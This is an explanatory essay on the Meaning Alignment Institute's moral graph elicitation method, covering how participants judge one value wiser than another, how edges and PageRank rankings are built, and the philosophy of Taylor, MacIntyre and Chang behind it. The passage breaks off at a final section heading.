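# Judging which of two values is wiser in a given context

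## What does it mean to call one value wiser than another?

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a research organisation, developed moral graph elicitation in 2023 as a method for working out which human values should guide an AI system. A chatbot first interviews several hundred people about what matters to them in some difficult situation and writes up each answer as a "value". The same people then compare values in pairs. Each person reads a short story about someone who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another, and says whether that someone became wiser, rather than which value they prefer, as in an ordinary survey. If enough readers say yes, an arrow goes from the old value to the new one. Together, the arrows form the moral graph, and the designers hope to train AI systems on it.

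One pair of values from the first trial came from a message to ChatGPT in which a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old son behave, because he refused to do his homework and spent all his time at the computer. When the interviewer asked what ChatGPT should take into account in its reply, participants' answers included "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reproduces both as the "values cards" that participants saw. The discipline card summarises the value in one line (ChatGPT should inspire and instil discipline) and lists four things to look for: examples of discipline that might inspire the user, role models who embody it, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement that disciplined action brings. The curiosity card lists three: moments when the user's eyes light up,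 signs of real curiosity, and openings to guide the user towards their passions.

The cards come with a transition story, written by a language model in the first person and just over a hundred words long. The narrator once believed that discipline was the key to success, stuck to routines, followed role models, and ended up exhausted and uninspired. Then a chat with a friend about astronomy led to hours of happy reading that the narrator didn't have to force. The narrator concludes that curiosity can bring growth and achievement in a more enjoyable and lasting way. Participants judge whether this person became wiser, answering yes, no or not sure, and each of them judges three such stories.

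Oddly, the story has no child or parent. The narrator is an adult who pushes themselves. A participant who says yes has to apply an amateur astronomer's lesson to a boy with homework, and then to a chatbot, since both cards describe what ChatGPT should do. On the last step, Klingefjord and colleagues concede that the best values for a language model may sometimes differ from the best values for a human in the same position.

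### Why anyone would ask this

OpenAI funded the work. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes awards of $100,000 to each of ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways for the public to help decide the rules that govern AI. The institute's entry was called "democratic fine-tuning", and Ryan Lowe, one of the paper's three authors, was a researcher at OpenAI for most of the work.

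*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's launch post of August 2023, presents the method as a response to the danger of AI that simply does what its operator wants. It warns that political campaigns would tune such models to enrage voters, and that armies and banks would replace people who sometimes refuse orders with systems that never do. The institute wanted models that could push back, and it thought the public would accept this only from a model whose values people recognised as their own.

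Klingefjord and colleagues reject voting and averaging as ways to combine many people's values, and call what an average would produce "the fat middle of wisdom". They give two reasons. First, people live in different circumstances, so a value that suits one household may be useless in another, and averaging loses the knowledge of what suits whom. Second, people learn. Someone who has raised three children may have dropped ideas that a new parent still holds, but a headcount gives both the same weight.

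The trial ran in 2023 with 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants chose one of three user questions, all picked to be divisive: the parent's question about homework, a Christian girl asking what to do as she considers an abortion, and a request to describe the weapons that the January 6th rioters used. The median participant took 15 minutes. In the interviews, 97% of participants got as far as a values card, and after merging duplicates the researchers had 85 values and 100 arrows. They then showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their value had ended up in a fair position. This is evidence that people found the process fair, but nobody had yet used a model trained on the result.

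### Values, cards and contexts

"Value" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Klingefjord and colleagues start from the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that values are the "not merely instrumental" criteria that people use in choosing. Their example is choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend. Whether the place allows for an intimate conversation counts as a value because it bears on something the person cherishes. Being open matters only as a condition of getting dinner, so it doesn't count as one.

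The paper calls the things a person pays attention to when making a choice "attentional policies". It keeps those that the person regards as part of living well, and defines a value as a set of these that people often use together in a particular kind of choice. The card lists that set under a title and a short summary.

One effect is to separate values that share a name. Klingefjord (2024), in *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, a talk with the same title as the paper, used honesty as the example. One person being honest attends to how their words feel in the body and whether they can fully endorse them. Another watches for ways the listener might hear a stronger claim than the speaker intended, and a third checks whether the evidence and methods are sound. These would become three different cards, which would show that two people who both praise honesty might hold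 different values.

The other intended effect is to get past slogans. One participant began the abortion interview by writing that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. The chatbot asked about the participant's own hard decisions and what they had paid attention to at the time. The resulting card, titled "Religious Adherence", covers feelings of loyalty, situations where the user's beliefs guide their decisions, actions in line with those beliefs, and the consequences of not adhering to them. Klingefjord and colleagues regard this as a substantial reduction in ideology. That seems generous, since the card still amounts to following the rules of one's religion. The participant also accepted it only for fellow Christians, reasoning that encouraging anyone else in their faith would mean encouraging a falsehood.

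Each comparison also has a context, a short phrase that describes the kind of situation it applies to. The context for comparing discipline and curiosity is "When motivation is an issue". Others from the trial are "when the user is in distress" and "when the user has a decision to make". A language model drafts these phrases from the user's question.

### The definition

Under the paper's Definition 2.3, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need to choose by B there. This could be because A made clear what was really important about B, or because it balanced B adequately with other important values.

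The definition describes what it is for a person to consider one value wiser than another, but it doesn't settle whether that person is right. Klingefjord and colleagues intend this. They want an account of moral learning that can proceed one local step at a time and needs no final justification, such as a rule to maximise pleasure.

The condition "once they have learned to choose by A" requires more than reading a card. Taken literally, it means the person best placed to judge curiosity against discipline is someone who has tried both. The trial instead asked people who might have tried neither about a fictional person who had tried both. Klingefjord and colleagues believe that participants can evaluate a piece of moral reasoning without having lived through it. That may well be true, but it is a claim about people's abilities, and the definition provides no evidence for it.

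The definition depends mostly on the phrase "no longer need". In an earlier version of the test, from the launch post, one consideration is more comprehensive than another if considering the first alone is enough. Suppose a mother stops enforcing a homework routine and starts building on what interests her son. If his homework now gets done, and she finds nothing the old routine achieved that the new approach doesn't, then curiosity has made discipline unnecessary for her. If he reads about planets until midnight and still won't touch his spelling list, she still needs discipline, and by this definition she should not call curiosity wiser.

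The same person might judge differently in another context, which is why the definition includes one. For example, a parent can stop using discipline to motivate a child but still use it to teach that child to cross a road.

The clause that begins with "because" rules out some ways of no longer needing a value. A father who gives up on homework has no more use for discipline either, but nobody would call that a gain in wisdom. The new value has to do something for the old one, and the definition gives two examples. It can clarify the old value, an idea the paper takes from Taylor, or balance it against other concerns, an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. The definition introduces these with "e.g.", so there may be others, but the paper doesn't name any. The discipline story is a case of clarifying, because the narrator finds that achievement and growth were the point of discipline all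 along. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same institute and a wider group of academics, illustrates balancing with the conflict between honesty and tact. Respect for the person one is talking to might be a more comprehensive value than either, if it explains when and why to put one before the other.

### What the question is not asking

A person can like one value better and still judge another wiser. A retired sergeant may love discipline, live by it happily, and still grant that a parent who moved from drilling a bored child to interesting him had learned something. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report on the trial, says explicitly that participants are not asked which value they like better. It is less certain whether participants keep the two judgments separate in practice. They see the ordinary word "wiser",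 and Klingefjord and colleagues admit that a carefully built story makes people more likely, but not certain, to use the word in the sense of the definition.

A wiser value does not have to be more general. "Being a good parent" is more general than "Inspiring Discipline", but it gives no guidance on the homework. The institute's report says that the arrows should point towards more comprehensive values, and that the cards are all about equally detailed because the same interview process produced them. A value is more comprehensive in this sense if it covers what the other value was for, which even a very specific value can do.

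In principle, an unusual value can be judged wiser than a more popular one. If more people named discipline than curiosity, discipline would win a vote on single values. The moral graph could still have an arrow from discipline to curiosity if enough people, including some who named discipline, agreed that the move was a gain.

The hardest line to draw is between an upgrade, which makes a person wiser, and what the paper calls a "shift in focus", where the person simply comes to care about something else. The paper illustrates a shift in focus with the same parenting question. Some participants had proposed fostering a healthy family environment. Participants found neither this nor igniting curiosity to be better, because there is no obvious further value that determines when each applies and why. Both values matter, and a parent who moves from one to the other has decided that a different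 good is important without learning anything about the first. The move from discipline to curiosity is supposed to differ because both values serve the same underlying good, a sense of achievement, and curiosity serves it more effectively.

There are two difficulties with this. First, people usually say "more effectively" about means, and the paper defines values as criteria that are not merely means. Perhaps discipline can be both something a parent cherishes and a means to achievement, but then a parent who gives it up may lose something even if the achievement still comes. Second, it is unclear who decides what the underlying good is. If discipline is about achievement, curiosity may well replace it, but if it is about learning to do dull things that other people depend on, curiosity is a different concern and the move is a shift in focus. Before they answer, participants read a story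 that treats achievement as the underlying good.

The two accounts of the trial also differ on whether participants could report a shift in focus. The paper lists three answers (yes, no and not sure), but according to the Meaning Alignment Institute there were four, including one for an unrelated or parallel concern. With only three answers, a participant who thinks the narrator just found a new interest has to choose between "no", which could also mean that the narrator became less wise, and "not sure", which suggests a doubt the participant doesn't have.

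### Two doubts

The first doubt about these judgments is that they are just majority opinion. Participants answer a question about wisdom, but an arrow still depends on how many of them give the same answer. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should follow people's aspirations and not their flaws, objects to aligning AI with aggregated preferences because majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms and a legitimate process can produce bad ones. Asking which value is wiser, instead of which one people prefer, might not change much. People could call a value wiser because they already like it, or because it sounds like what sensible people think these days. The institute's best reply is that the trial found Republicans and Democrats who had backed different values and then agreed that some third value was wiser than either. A poll of favourites would not reveal that agreement, but one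 would also expect it if the third value were merely bland enough for everyone.

The second doubt is that the question assumes a view of moral progress that many people would dispute. *Human Moral Learning*, a set of notes on the theory behind the method, describes people who find their working values inadequate in some situation, go through a period of learning, and arrive at new values they recognise as upgrades. The notes call this an idealised model. But people can see opposite changes as upgrades. The participant who wrote about Jesus also told the chatbot about moving away from being pro-choice, and described the change as having matured in faith. Plenty of people have moved the other way and would describe it in much the same terms.

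Edelman and colleagues say that their approach constrains the form of values but not their content. However, the comparison presupposes that some values can reflect a better understanding than others, and the launch post acknowledges that this step assumes people can find a balance between values and agree on it. Someone who thinks that certain goods conflict permanently, or that wisdom means staying faithful to what one has inherited, does not share that assumption. They can answer "no" to every story, but the graph then has fewer arrows and does not record why they refused.

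## How do individual judgments become a graph and a ranking?

The trial produced a winning value for each context from about 485 finished interviews. A language model merged cards that meant the same thing, chose which values to compare and wrote the stories. Participants then judged the stories, and a formula turned their judgments into a ranking.

### Merging the cards

Two participants rarely describe a value in the same words, so the process must first identify when they mean the same one. Klingefjord and colleagues keep a pool of "canonical" cards, which starts empty. When an interview ends, the model writes a card but doesn't show it to the participant yet. The software converts the card's attentional policies, without its title and summary, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. Similar texts get similar numbers, so the software can find the existing cards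 closest to the new one. It then prompts the model to check whether any of these cards describes the same value. If one does, the participant sees that card and says how well it fits. If none does, the software adds the new card to the pool.

Two cards count as the same value only if they meet four conditions. Someone following one card would attend to exactly the same things as someone following the other. Each author would feel that the other's card fully captures what they care about. The cards are about equally detailed. Both authors would regard any remaining difference between the lists as an oversight and agree to correct it. These conditions are strict, but a language model applies them by guessing what the two authors would say about each other's cards, and only one author is present to object.

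When the researchers checked afterwards, 95% of participants felt the merged card represented them well. The pool starts empty, so the first person to express a value sets its wording for everyone who comes later, but few people seem to have minded.

Merging reduced the cards to 85 values, an average of between five and six people per value. If fewer cards had been merged, participants would have spread the same number of judgments over many more pairs. Further merging would have put distinct ideas, such as the three kinds of honesty, on one card, so nobody could have judged a move between them.

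Participants also saw six cards and picked those they thought wise to apply to their question. Some of the cards came from the other two questions, so someone who had chosen the parenting question might see a card from the one about rioters' weapons. People picked cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and those from the other questions 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations, but the figures would be the same if people picked whatever sounded good, whether or not it suited the question. These picks are votes for single values and don't create arrows.

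### Writing the stories

The arrows come from the transition stories. To decide which stories to write, GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the interviews, groups values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of one another, working in the background during the trial. People can judge only the pairs it groups together, which limits the arrows the graph can contain. The 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, and the finished graph has arrows for at most 3% of them. If two values have no arrow between them, it is most likely because nobody compared them.

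GPT-4 writes each story by answering a chain of prompts. Klingefjord and colleagues reproduce the whole chain for discipline and curiosity:

1. The first prompt asks what both values were really about. The model answers, in the narrator's voice, that the reason for instilling discipline was to foster achievement and personal growth.
2. The next asks what became clearer about the old value. The answer is that curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone.
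3. Further prompts go through items on the discipline card and ask how each one changed. The narrator now finds inspiring examples and role models among curious people too. Guiding the user towards their passions takes the place of strategies for discipline, and the sense of achievement that comes from following one's curiosity turns out to be more fulfilling.
4. The model turns these answers into the story about astronomy.

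Participants see only the story and the two cards, so they miss much of what is in the intermediate answers. In those answers, the narrator wants to instil discipline in somebody and to guide "the user", but neither aim appears in the story. The story also reduces the item-by-item comparison to a few phrases, although that comparison would best help a reader decide whether someone with curiosity still needs discipline.

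The chain closely follows the definition of a wiser value, since an upgrade is supposed to clarify what mattered about the old value. But asking a language model what two values were really about presupposes that they share something, and the model will usually come up with an answer. If the grouping step had wrongly paired igniting curiosity with fostering a healthy family environment, the chain could have written a story in which both were about the child's wellbeing. Participants would then have had to notice that the move was a shift in focus. Klingefjord and colleagues say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway participants.

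### Who judges which story

Each participant judges the three stories closest to their own value, as measured by the angle between embeddings. Someone who talked about motivating a child would probably see the discipline story, while someone who talked about family harmony might not. This gives people stories on a subject they care about, but it also means that the raters of any one arrow are not a representative sample of Americans, even though the 500 participants were. For example, if people who care about discipline are more likely to belong to one party or age group, the raters of the discipline story will be too.

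The Meaning Alignment Institute originally planned, according to its launch post, to ask participants whether some other value was more comprehensive than the one they had just articulated. They would have known one of the two values firsthand, whereas in the trial neither had to be their own. People may find it easier to judge a stranger's values fairly than to admit that their own fall short.

The graph was built from few judgments per arrow. If 500 people judged three stories each, they made at most 1,500 judgments, an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows in the final graph. The average must be lower if any judgments went to pairs that never became arrows. The judgments were probably also spread unevenly, because a value that first came up near the end of the trial had few participants left to consider it.

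### From judgments to arrows

These documents use "edge" in two ways. In the launch post and the paper's formal definition of a moral graph, an edge is one participant's view that one value is wiser than another. Elsewhere, it is an arrow drawn only if enough participants agreed. "Edge" has the second meaning here, as it does in the published graph.

The accounts differ on how much agreement an edge needs. Klingefjord and colleagues require only that a majority of participants judge one value wiser than the other in the given context. The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report is stricter. Raters choose among four answers (wiser, less wise, unrelated concern and unsure), and most must say "wiser". Even then, the researchers discard the edge if a substantial minority judge the other value wiser or if the answers have high entropy, meaning they are widely scattered.

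The entropy is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over the four answers, where *p* is the share of raters who gave each answer. It is zero when everyone gives the same answer and reaches its maximum of 2 bits when all four answers are equally common. Suppose 15 people judge a story. Twelve say "wiser" and the other three answers get one vote each. The twelve votes contribute 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.26 bits, and each single vote also contributes about 0.26, for a total of 1.04 bits.

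Now suppose only eight people say "wiser", one says "less wise", three call the new value an unrelated concern and three are unsure. The entropy rises to 1.67. A majority still says "wiser", and only one person would reverse the arrow, so this pair gets an edge under the paper's rule. Under the October rules it might not, depending on the cut-off.

| Wiser | Less wise | Unrelated concern | Unsure | Entropy (bits) | Majority says "wiser"? |
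|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.67 | Yes |
| 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 13 | 1 | 0.70 | No |

Entropy would be a poor test on its own. A split of eight to seven is about as contested as a vote can get, but its entropy is slightly lower than that of the 12-vote near-consensus because all the votes fall on just two answers. The rule about a substantial minority is needed to catch this case. Entropy is lower still when 13 of 15 raters call the new value an unrelated concern. They agree that the person's focus shifted, and only the need for a majority keeps this from becoming an edge.

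Neither document gives the cut-offs for a substantial minority, for too much entropy, or for how many people must judge a pair before it counts. The October report mentions three tests but describes only two. The third may be a minimum number of votes, since the report elsewhere mentions pairs with "enough voter data". It refers readers to the code for details, and OpenAI released the grant teams' code in January 2024. We can't tell from the two documents alone whether a split like 8, 1, 3, 3 produced an edge.

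With so few raters, the cut-offs matter a lot. Suppose Americans were evenly divided between "wiser" and all the other answers. A random group of 15 would still produce a majority for "wiser" half the time, but 12 or more such votes less than 2% of the time. A bare majority is therefore very weak evidence that the public agrees. In both accounts, edges stand for broad agreement, and the October rules, if the cut-offs were strict, would come much closer to ensuring it.

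### What the trial produced

The numbers in the two accounts don't match either. Klingefjord and colleagues report 100 edges among the 85 values. According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's October report, 71 candidate edges had enough votes to consider, and the researchers dropped two because participants disagreed about the direction, which leaves 69 at most. A looser rule, such as a simple majority or a lower minimum number of votes, could account for the extra edges in the later paper, but this is a guess. The paper also mentions leaving out unresolved conflicts "about 4% of the time", without saying what the 4% is a share of. For those conflicts the graph contains no recommendation, and an AI system would have to use its own discretion.

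Two disputed edges out of 71 is weaker evidence of agreement on topics such as abortion than it seems, because GPT-4 had already selected the pairs by looking for moves it could present as a gain in wisdom. People rarely disputed the direction of those moves, but that is a much easier test than settling an arbitrary pair of rival values. The figure also leaves out any candidates that failed because the answers were too scattered.

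In a cycle, raters judge B wiser than A, C wiser than B, and A wiser than C, so none of the three comes out as the wisest. Klingefjord and colleagues found one small cycle in the trial's graph and ignored its edges. For harder cases, they suggest building separate personalised models or falling back on a vote. The Meaning Alignment Institute's launch post treats cycles as a warning that participants have stopped asking what is wise and started protecting their own group. It proposes removing the edges and votes involved and leaving the dispute to some other procedure.

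They also cite the single cycle as evidence that the graph is coherent, but this evidence is weak. If people compare three values in all three pairings and answer at random, a cycle results a quarter of the time (two of the eight ways to draw the arrows). For a ring of five values, the chance is only one in sixteen. The average value in this graph has little more than two arrows attached, counting both incoming and outgoing, so there are few rings in which a cycle could form.

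### From arrows to a ranking

Klingefjord and colleagues find the winning value in each context using PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A value scores higher when more arrows point to it, and arrows from high-scoring values count for more. They compare this to filling an unusual job by asking everyone to name the best person they know and following the chain of referrals, rather than asking everyone in the world to vote for a candidate.

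The Meaning Alignment Institute's launch post makes the same case with three people. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Alice has in effect endorsed Betty's judgment on this subject, and Betty "ought to know", so it seems reasonable to count Alice as supporting Carla's value too. This is a good argument for the process planned in the launch post, in which Betty would have compared Carla's value with her own. It is weaker for the trial, where readers of the story supplied the arrow from Betty's value to Carla's, and Betty may not have been among them. The method also requires that if Carla's value is wiser than Betty's, and Betty's is wiser than Alice's, then Carla's is wiser than Alice's. The paper assumes this after checking a single step.

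In a small example, one context has four values, with arrows from B to A, from C to A, and from A to D. A value's score is the share of time that an imaginary reader spends there while moving around the graph. At each step, the reader follows an arrow with probability 0.85, known as the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a value at random. D has no outgoing arrow, so from there the reader always jumps at random.

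Nothing points to B or C, so each gets only a base score from random jumps. A gets the base score plus 0.85 times the scores of B and C, or 2.7 times the base score. D gets the base score plus 0.85 times A's score, or about 3.3 times the base score. The scores must add up to 1, so B and C get about 0.125 each, A gets about 0.34 and D gets about 0.41.

D wins with one incoming arrow, even though A has two. The designers intend this result because the people who judged A wiser than B or C never said that it was wiser than D. On the abortion question, they report that PageRank raised a value common among women who had considered an abortion, while a count of direct votes did not.

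But the top place can depend on a single arrow. Without the arrow from A to D, A leads with 0.47, and D drops into a three-way tie for last place with 0.18. If that arrow had 8 of 15 votes and a simple majority was enough, one person answering differently would have changed the winner. Basic PageRank also gives an arrow with 8 votes the same weight as one with 12.

The winner also depends on the damping factor. In this example, D wins if the factor is above 0.5, A wins if it is below 0.5, and the two tie at exactly 0.5. Klingefjord and colleagues don't say which factor they used, although 0.85 is the usual choice. The launch post treats how far to follow the arrows up the "wisdom gradient" as a political choice, and describes an adjustable setting for it. Counting only direct votes would be the easiest to defend as democratic. Following the arrows further might find wiser values, but fewer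 people would have picked them.

PageRank can also go wrong for a reason unrelated to the number of raters. Suppose participants also judge a fifth value, E, to be wiser than A. PageRank splits the score that A passes on equally between D and E, which leaves A with 0.30 and the other two with 0.24 each. A now comes first, even though people judged two values wiser than it. Splitting the score makes some sense for web pages, because a link is a weaker recommendation when the page links to many others. For values it seems perverse, since a second arrow leading away from A is further evidence that A is not the wisest. One remedy would be to consider only values with no arrows leading away from them.

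Small errors at the top of the ranking would matter because the researchers propose judging replies against only the highest-ranking value. For each message in a conversation, a developer would identify the context and look up its top value. People or a language model would then score possible replies by how well they fit that value. As an alternative that doesn't depend on a single winner, the researchers suggest writing a reply for every value that applies in the context and training the system to prefer replies based on values further along the arrows. The system would then learn to prefer both D's and E's replies to A's.

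## How can a change of values count as learning without an outside standard?

The moral graph has no independent measure of wisdom to check people's judgments against, and Klingefjord and colleagues think it doesn't need one. They rely on Charles Taylor's argument that people can show one view to be better than another without first agreeing on a standard for judging both. If Taylor is right, moving from valuing discipline to valuing curiosity could be learning in much the same sense as moving from a bad theory of motion to a better one.

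### Arguing from what the other person accepts

Taylor's *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989) starts with abortion, also one of the trial's three topics. One side finds it self-evident that a foetus is not a person, and the other that it is a human life and that ending it is murder. Neither side can persuade the other, and many people conclude that reason can't settle moral disagreements at all. Taylor reports that most beginners in philosophy say something like this.

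Taylor thinks they have the wrong idea of what an argument must do. They assume that to show someone is wrong, you must find facts or principles that the person has to accept and that disprove their position. Taylor calls this "apodeictic" reasoning, which roughly means proof. He agrees that nobody can prove a basic moral principle to an opponent who clearly and wholeheartedly rejects it, because anything both sides accept will be too weak to settle the dispute.

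But Taylor doubts that we meet many such opponents. His example is the Nazis, who accepted the same rule against killing as everyone else but made excuses for exceptions to it. They claimed that their victims were not really human, had committed terrible crimes, or were a mortal danger to others, not that murder was acceptable. A critic therefore only has to show that the excuses are false, without proving the rule. Taylor calls this "ad hominem" reasoning, meaning an argument that starts from what a particular person already accepts, not the fallacy of attacking the speaker.

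One objection is that people are committed to many things they would be better off without. A smoker may be unable to stop wanting cigarettes, but that doesn't show they ought to smoke. Taylor replies that the argument must appeal to what he calls "strong evaluation". A person evaluates something strongly if they see it as making a claim on them, so that someone who stopped caring about it would be insensitive, brutish or morally perverse. Wanting an ice cream after lunch is a weak evaluation, because nothing is wrong with a person who stops wanting one. The method's rule that values must be "not merely instrumental" comes from the same part of Taylor's philosophy.

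### Why the story has to work in only one direction

People usually think a comparison rests on two separate scores, as when a football team wins by three goals to two. Taylor thinks we can also compare two views by examining the move from one to the other. He credits this idea to the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's 1977 essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, which MacIntyre reprinted in 2006.

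MacIntyre begins with ordinary people whose understanding of their own situation collapses. A man who believed his colleagues valued him suddenly loses his job. Someone falls out of love and needs to know how they could have been so mistaken. Evidence that had seemed to clearly support one interpretation now fits rival ones equally well. MacIntyre calls this an "epistemological crisis". In a passage that the philosopher of mathematics David Corfield quotes in *More about MacIntyre* (2006), he says the person needs a new story that explains both how they could reasonably have held their old beliefs and how those beliefs misled them so badly.

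MacIntyre later made this more precise. According to *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* (Lutz, 2019), he required the new account to solve the problem that caused the crisis, explain why the old account was open to that kind of failure, and fit both accounts into the larger story of the person or tradition.

Taylor adds the condition that a move from X to Y is a gain only if nobody can tell an equally plausible story in which someone gains by moving from Y to X. This condition largely replaces an outside standard. If both stories are equally plausible, neither is evidence that one view is better than the other.

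### Three arguments that a change is a gain

Taylor describes three kinds of argument that can meet this condition, and each is further from ordinary proof than the one before.

**The later view explains the earlier one's difficulties.** Followers of Aristotle held that nothing moves unless something is moving it. This made it hard to explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon, and philosophers at Padua and elsewhere searched in vain for something pushing it. Galileo and his successors stopped treating continued motion as something that needs a cause. This solved the puzzle and explained why the Aristotelians had struggled with it for so long, since they had been looking for a cause that didn't exist. The Aristotelians knew they had a problem, so both sides could recognise the evidence against the Aristotelian view.

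**The earlier view cannot explain the later one's success.** Taylor then considers a larger change, from the tradition of Plato and Aristotle to modern science. In the older tradition, understanding nature meant seeing it as a meaningful order and finding one's proper place in it. In modern science, it means understanding nature as a mechanic understands an engine. One could argue that each side does well by its own standard, and that modern civilisation has failed badly at living in harmony with nature. Taylor thinks a debate between the two on Mount Olympus, before either had produced results, would have been a draw.

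However, the older view also implied that people who tinkered with matter would never find exact, universal laws. When they did find them, defenders of the older view couldn't explain why. Nor could they dismiss the discoveries as irrelevant, because everyone already recognises that knowing how to deal with the world in practice is a kind of understanding.

Taylor finds a moral counterpart in changed attitudes to pain. He recalls the philosopher Michel Foucault's description of the public torture and execution of a mid-eighteenth-century parricide, and finds it hard to imagine modern western parents taking their children to such a spectacle without unease. People at the time thought pain mattered, but they also thought that a terrible crime upset an order that ran through both the cosmos and society, and that only a terrible punishment could restore the balance. For someone who no longer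 believes in that order, nothing is left to outweigh the badness of the pain, so they can reject the torture without adopting any new moral principle.

This is a persuasive case, but it depends on rejecting the old cosmology, as Taylor acknowledges. He adds that the change had other causes, some of which may have been sinister. It is also a relatively easy case, because much of the learning was about how the universe works, which is a factual matter. Two people who agree on the facts and still rank discipline and curiosity differently would have less basis for judging which ranking is wiser.

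**The move itself removes an error.** In the arguments above, we conclude that the move was a gain because the later view does better. Taylor thinks we sometimes reason the other way and trust the later view because we know the move to it corrected a mistake. Suppose someone walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant. They shake their head, rub their eyes and look again carefully, and it is still there. They now trust what they see, even though a pink elephant is no more likely than before, because they know looking carefully reduces errors.

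Taylor's other two examples concern feelings and morals. Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has assumed that love and resentment can't go together. When he sees that they can, he no longer doubts that he loves her. Pete screams at his parents, is arrogant towards his younger siblings and feels constantly cheated. He eventually realises he has been assuming that the eldest child deserves more. He would never have defended that principle if someone had stated it, and he drops it once he sees it clearly. Pete may still be fooling himself, but he is confident that he has grown morally because he knows what confusion he got rid of.

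A friend or a social worker could help Joe or Pete by suggesting an interpretation of their feelings. If they accept it, the change follows. Taylor believes this is the most common form of practical reasoning in our lives.

These arguments support only the claim that Y is better than X, whatever else turns out to be true. Some Z may be better still. MacIntyre illustrates this by comparing Hamlet with the heroine of Jane Austen's *Emma*. Emma discovers that she has misjudged her friend Harriet's social position, adopts Mr Knightley's view, and takes it to be the truth. Hamlet's crisis shows that any new understanding may also fail. MacIntyre complains that philosophers have usually been like Emma. The narrator of the discipline story is like her too, since the story ends with curiosity as the answer. The moral graph is a little closer to the lesson of Hamlet's crisis, because participants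 can always add an arrow that leads away from the current winner.

### Values that include other values

The method takes the idea of balancing values from Ruth Chang, who was working on a different problem. In *All Things Considered* (2004), she asks how one option can be better overall when it is better in some ways and worse in others.

Suppose a philosophy department has one place left for a graduate student. Alyssa has flair and originality but is somewhat unclear, while Bertrand has little flair and is slightly clearer. Most people would choose Alyssa. Chang says originality counts for so much here because the department is looking for philosophical promise. She calls this a more comprehensive value, which has originality and clarity as parts and determines how much each matters. She suggests that we rely on such a value in most cases where we sensibly weigh unlike things, even when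 we can't say what it is.

She objects to two alternatives. The first is that values simply interact, as physical forces do, and nothing further determines their weights. But a cheap sandwich matters more, compared with a healthy meal, to someone with twenty dollars than to someone with fifty, and on this view each such difference would be a separate basic fact with no general explanation. The second is that a purpose or principle determines the weights. But the purpose of appointing a philosopher doesn't determine how much weight a committee should give originality. The purpose of appointing the *best* philosopher does, but only because it relies on an idea of what makes a good philosopher, which is again a more comprehensive value.

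If a friend asks what you think of a novel that took her five years to write, and you think the ending fails, honesty favours telling her and tact favours keeping quiet. Edelman and colleagues propose respect as the more comprehensive value. Respect might explain why you should tell her while she can still revise the book, and why you shouldn't bring it up at the launch party. If it does, you no longer have to choose between honesty and tact as separate rules, although both still matter.

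Chang admits that she can't explain what holds a comprehensive value together, but she compares it to the picture on a jigsaw puzzle, which determines where each piece belongs. Many of these values have no name. Two secretaries in 1950 could have agreed that a boss who demanded sexual favours was worse than one who treated predatory behaviour as a joke, years before anyone spoke of "sexual harassment". *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being* extends the idea to conflicts between duty and self-interest, such as whether to keep a promise to go with a friend to the dentist or hear a rare performance by a favourite artist. Chang thinks different conflicts of this kind may involve different nameless values, and no single value has to settle them all.

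Sceptics suspect that these are "Frankenstein" values, stitched together by philosophers who want unity where there is none. Chang's test is whether people can be wrong about how much each component counts. If you had to choose the best of a corkscrew, a quadratic equation and a plate of sea urchin sushi, judged by usefulness, mathematical beauty and taste, you wouldn't know how to weigh them against each other. You could declare that beauty counts ten times as much as taste, but you would be making up the formula, and nobody could say you had the weights wrong. Philosophical promise is a real comprehensive value, and a committee that thought neat handwriting mattered more than originality would be mistaken about it.

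The test helps identify clear cases, but it doesn't explain what makes a set of values fit together. *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* criticises Chang's arguments that her account succeeds where its rivals fail. Someone who thinks the weights are basic facts could say that she has replaced one mystery with another. She replies that even ordinary values such as beauty have parts that fit together in ways nobody can explain, and we don't doubt that beauty is a value.

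The method departs from Chang in two ways. First, her account describes what makes a choice rational at a given moment, not how people learn. She says that a person can make the right choice without thinking of the comprehensive value. A kind, candid friend may have acted out of respect for years without thinking of it as respect. Klingefjord and colleagues turned the relation between a value and its parts into an account of how a person grows. This extension is reasonable, because someone who understands what honesty and tact are both for may handle new situations better, but it needs its own defence.

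The other departure concerns shifts in focus, such as the one Klingefjord and colleagues see between curiosity and a healthy family environment because no balancing value is "obvious". On Chang's view, this is weak evidence, since a comprehensive value is often not obvious. Good parenting, for example, might include both and determine how much each matters on a particular evening. A graph made of titled cards could easily miss a value that has no name yet. But the interview questions are about what people pay attention to, and the two secretaries could have answered them well.

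Klingefjord and colleagues also cite the philosopher David Velleman, who argues in *Practical Reflection* (1989) that people want to understand what they are doing, and that this gives them a reason to act in ways that make sense to them. A change of values would then be an advance if it made a person's choices easier for that person to understand. This fits the discipline story, whose narrator comes to see why the routines were so tiring. But better self-understanding doesn't guarantee better values. A swindler might realize that he enjoys fooling people, and so understand his choices better, but keep swindling.

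### What the method keeps

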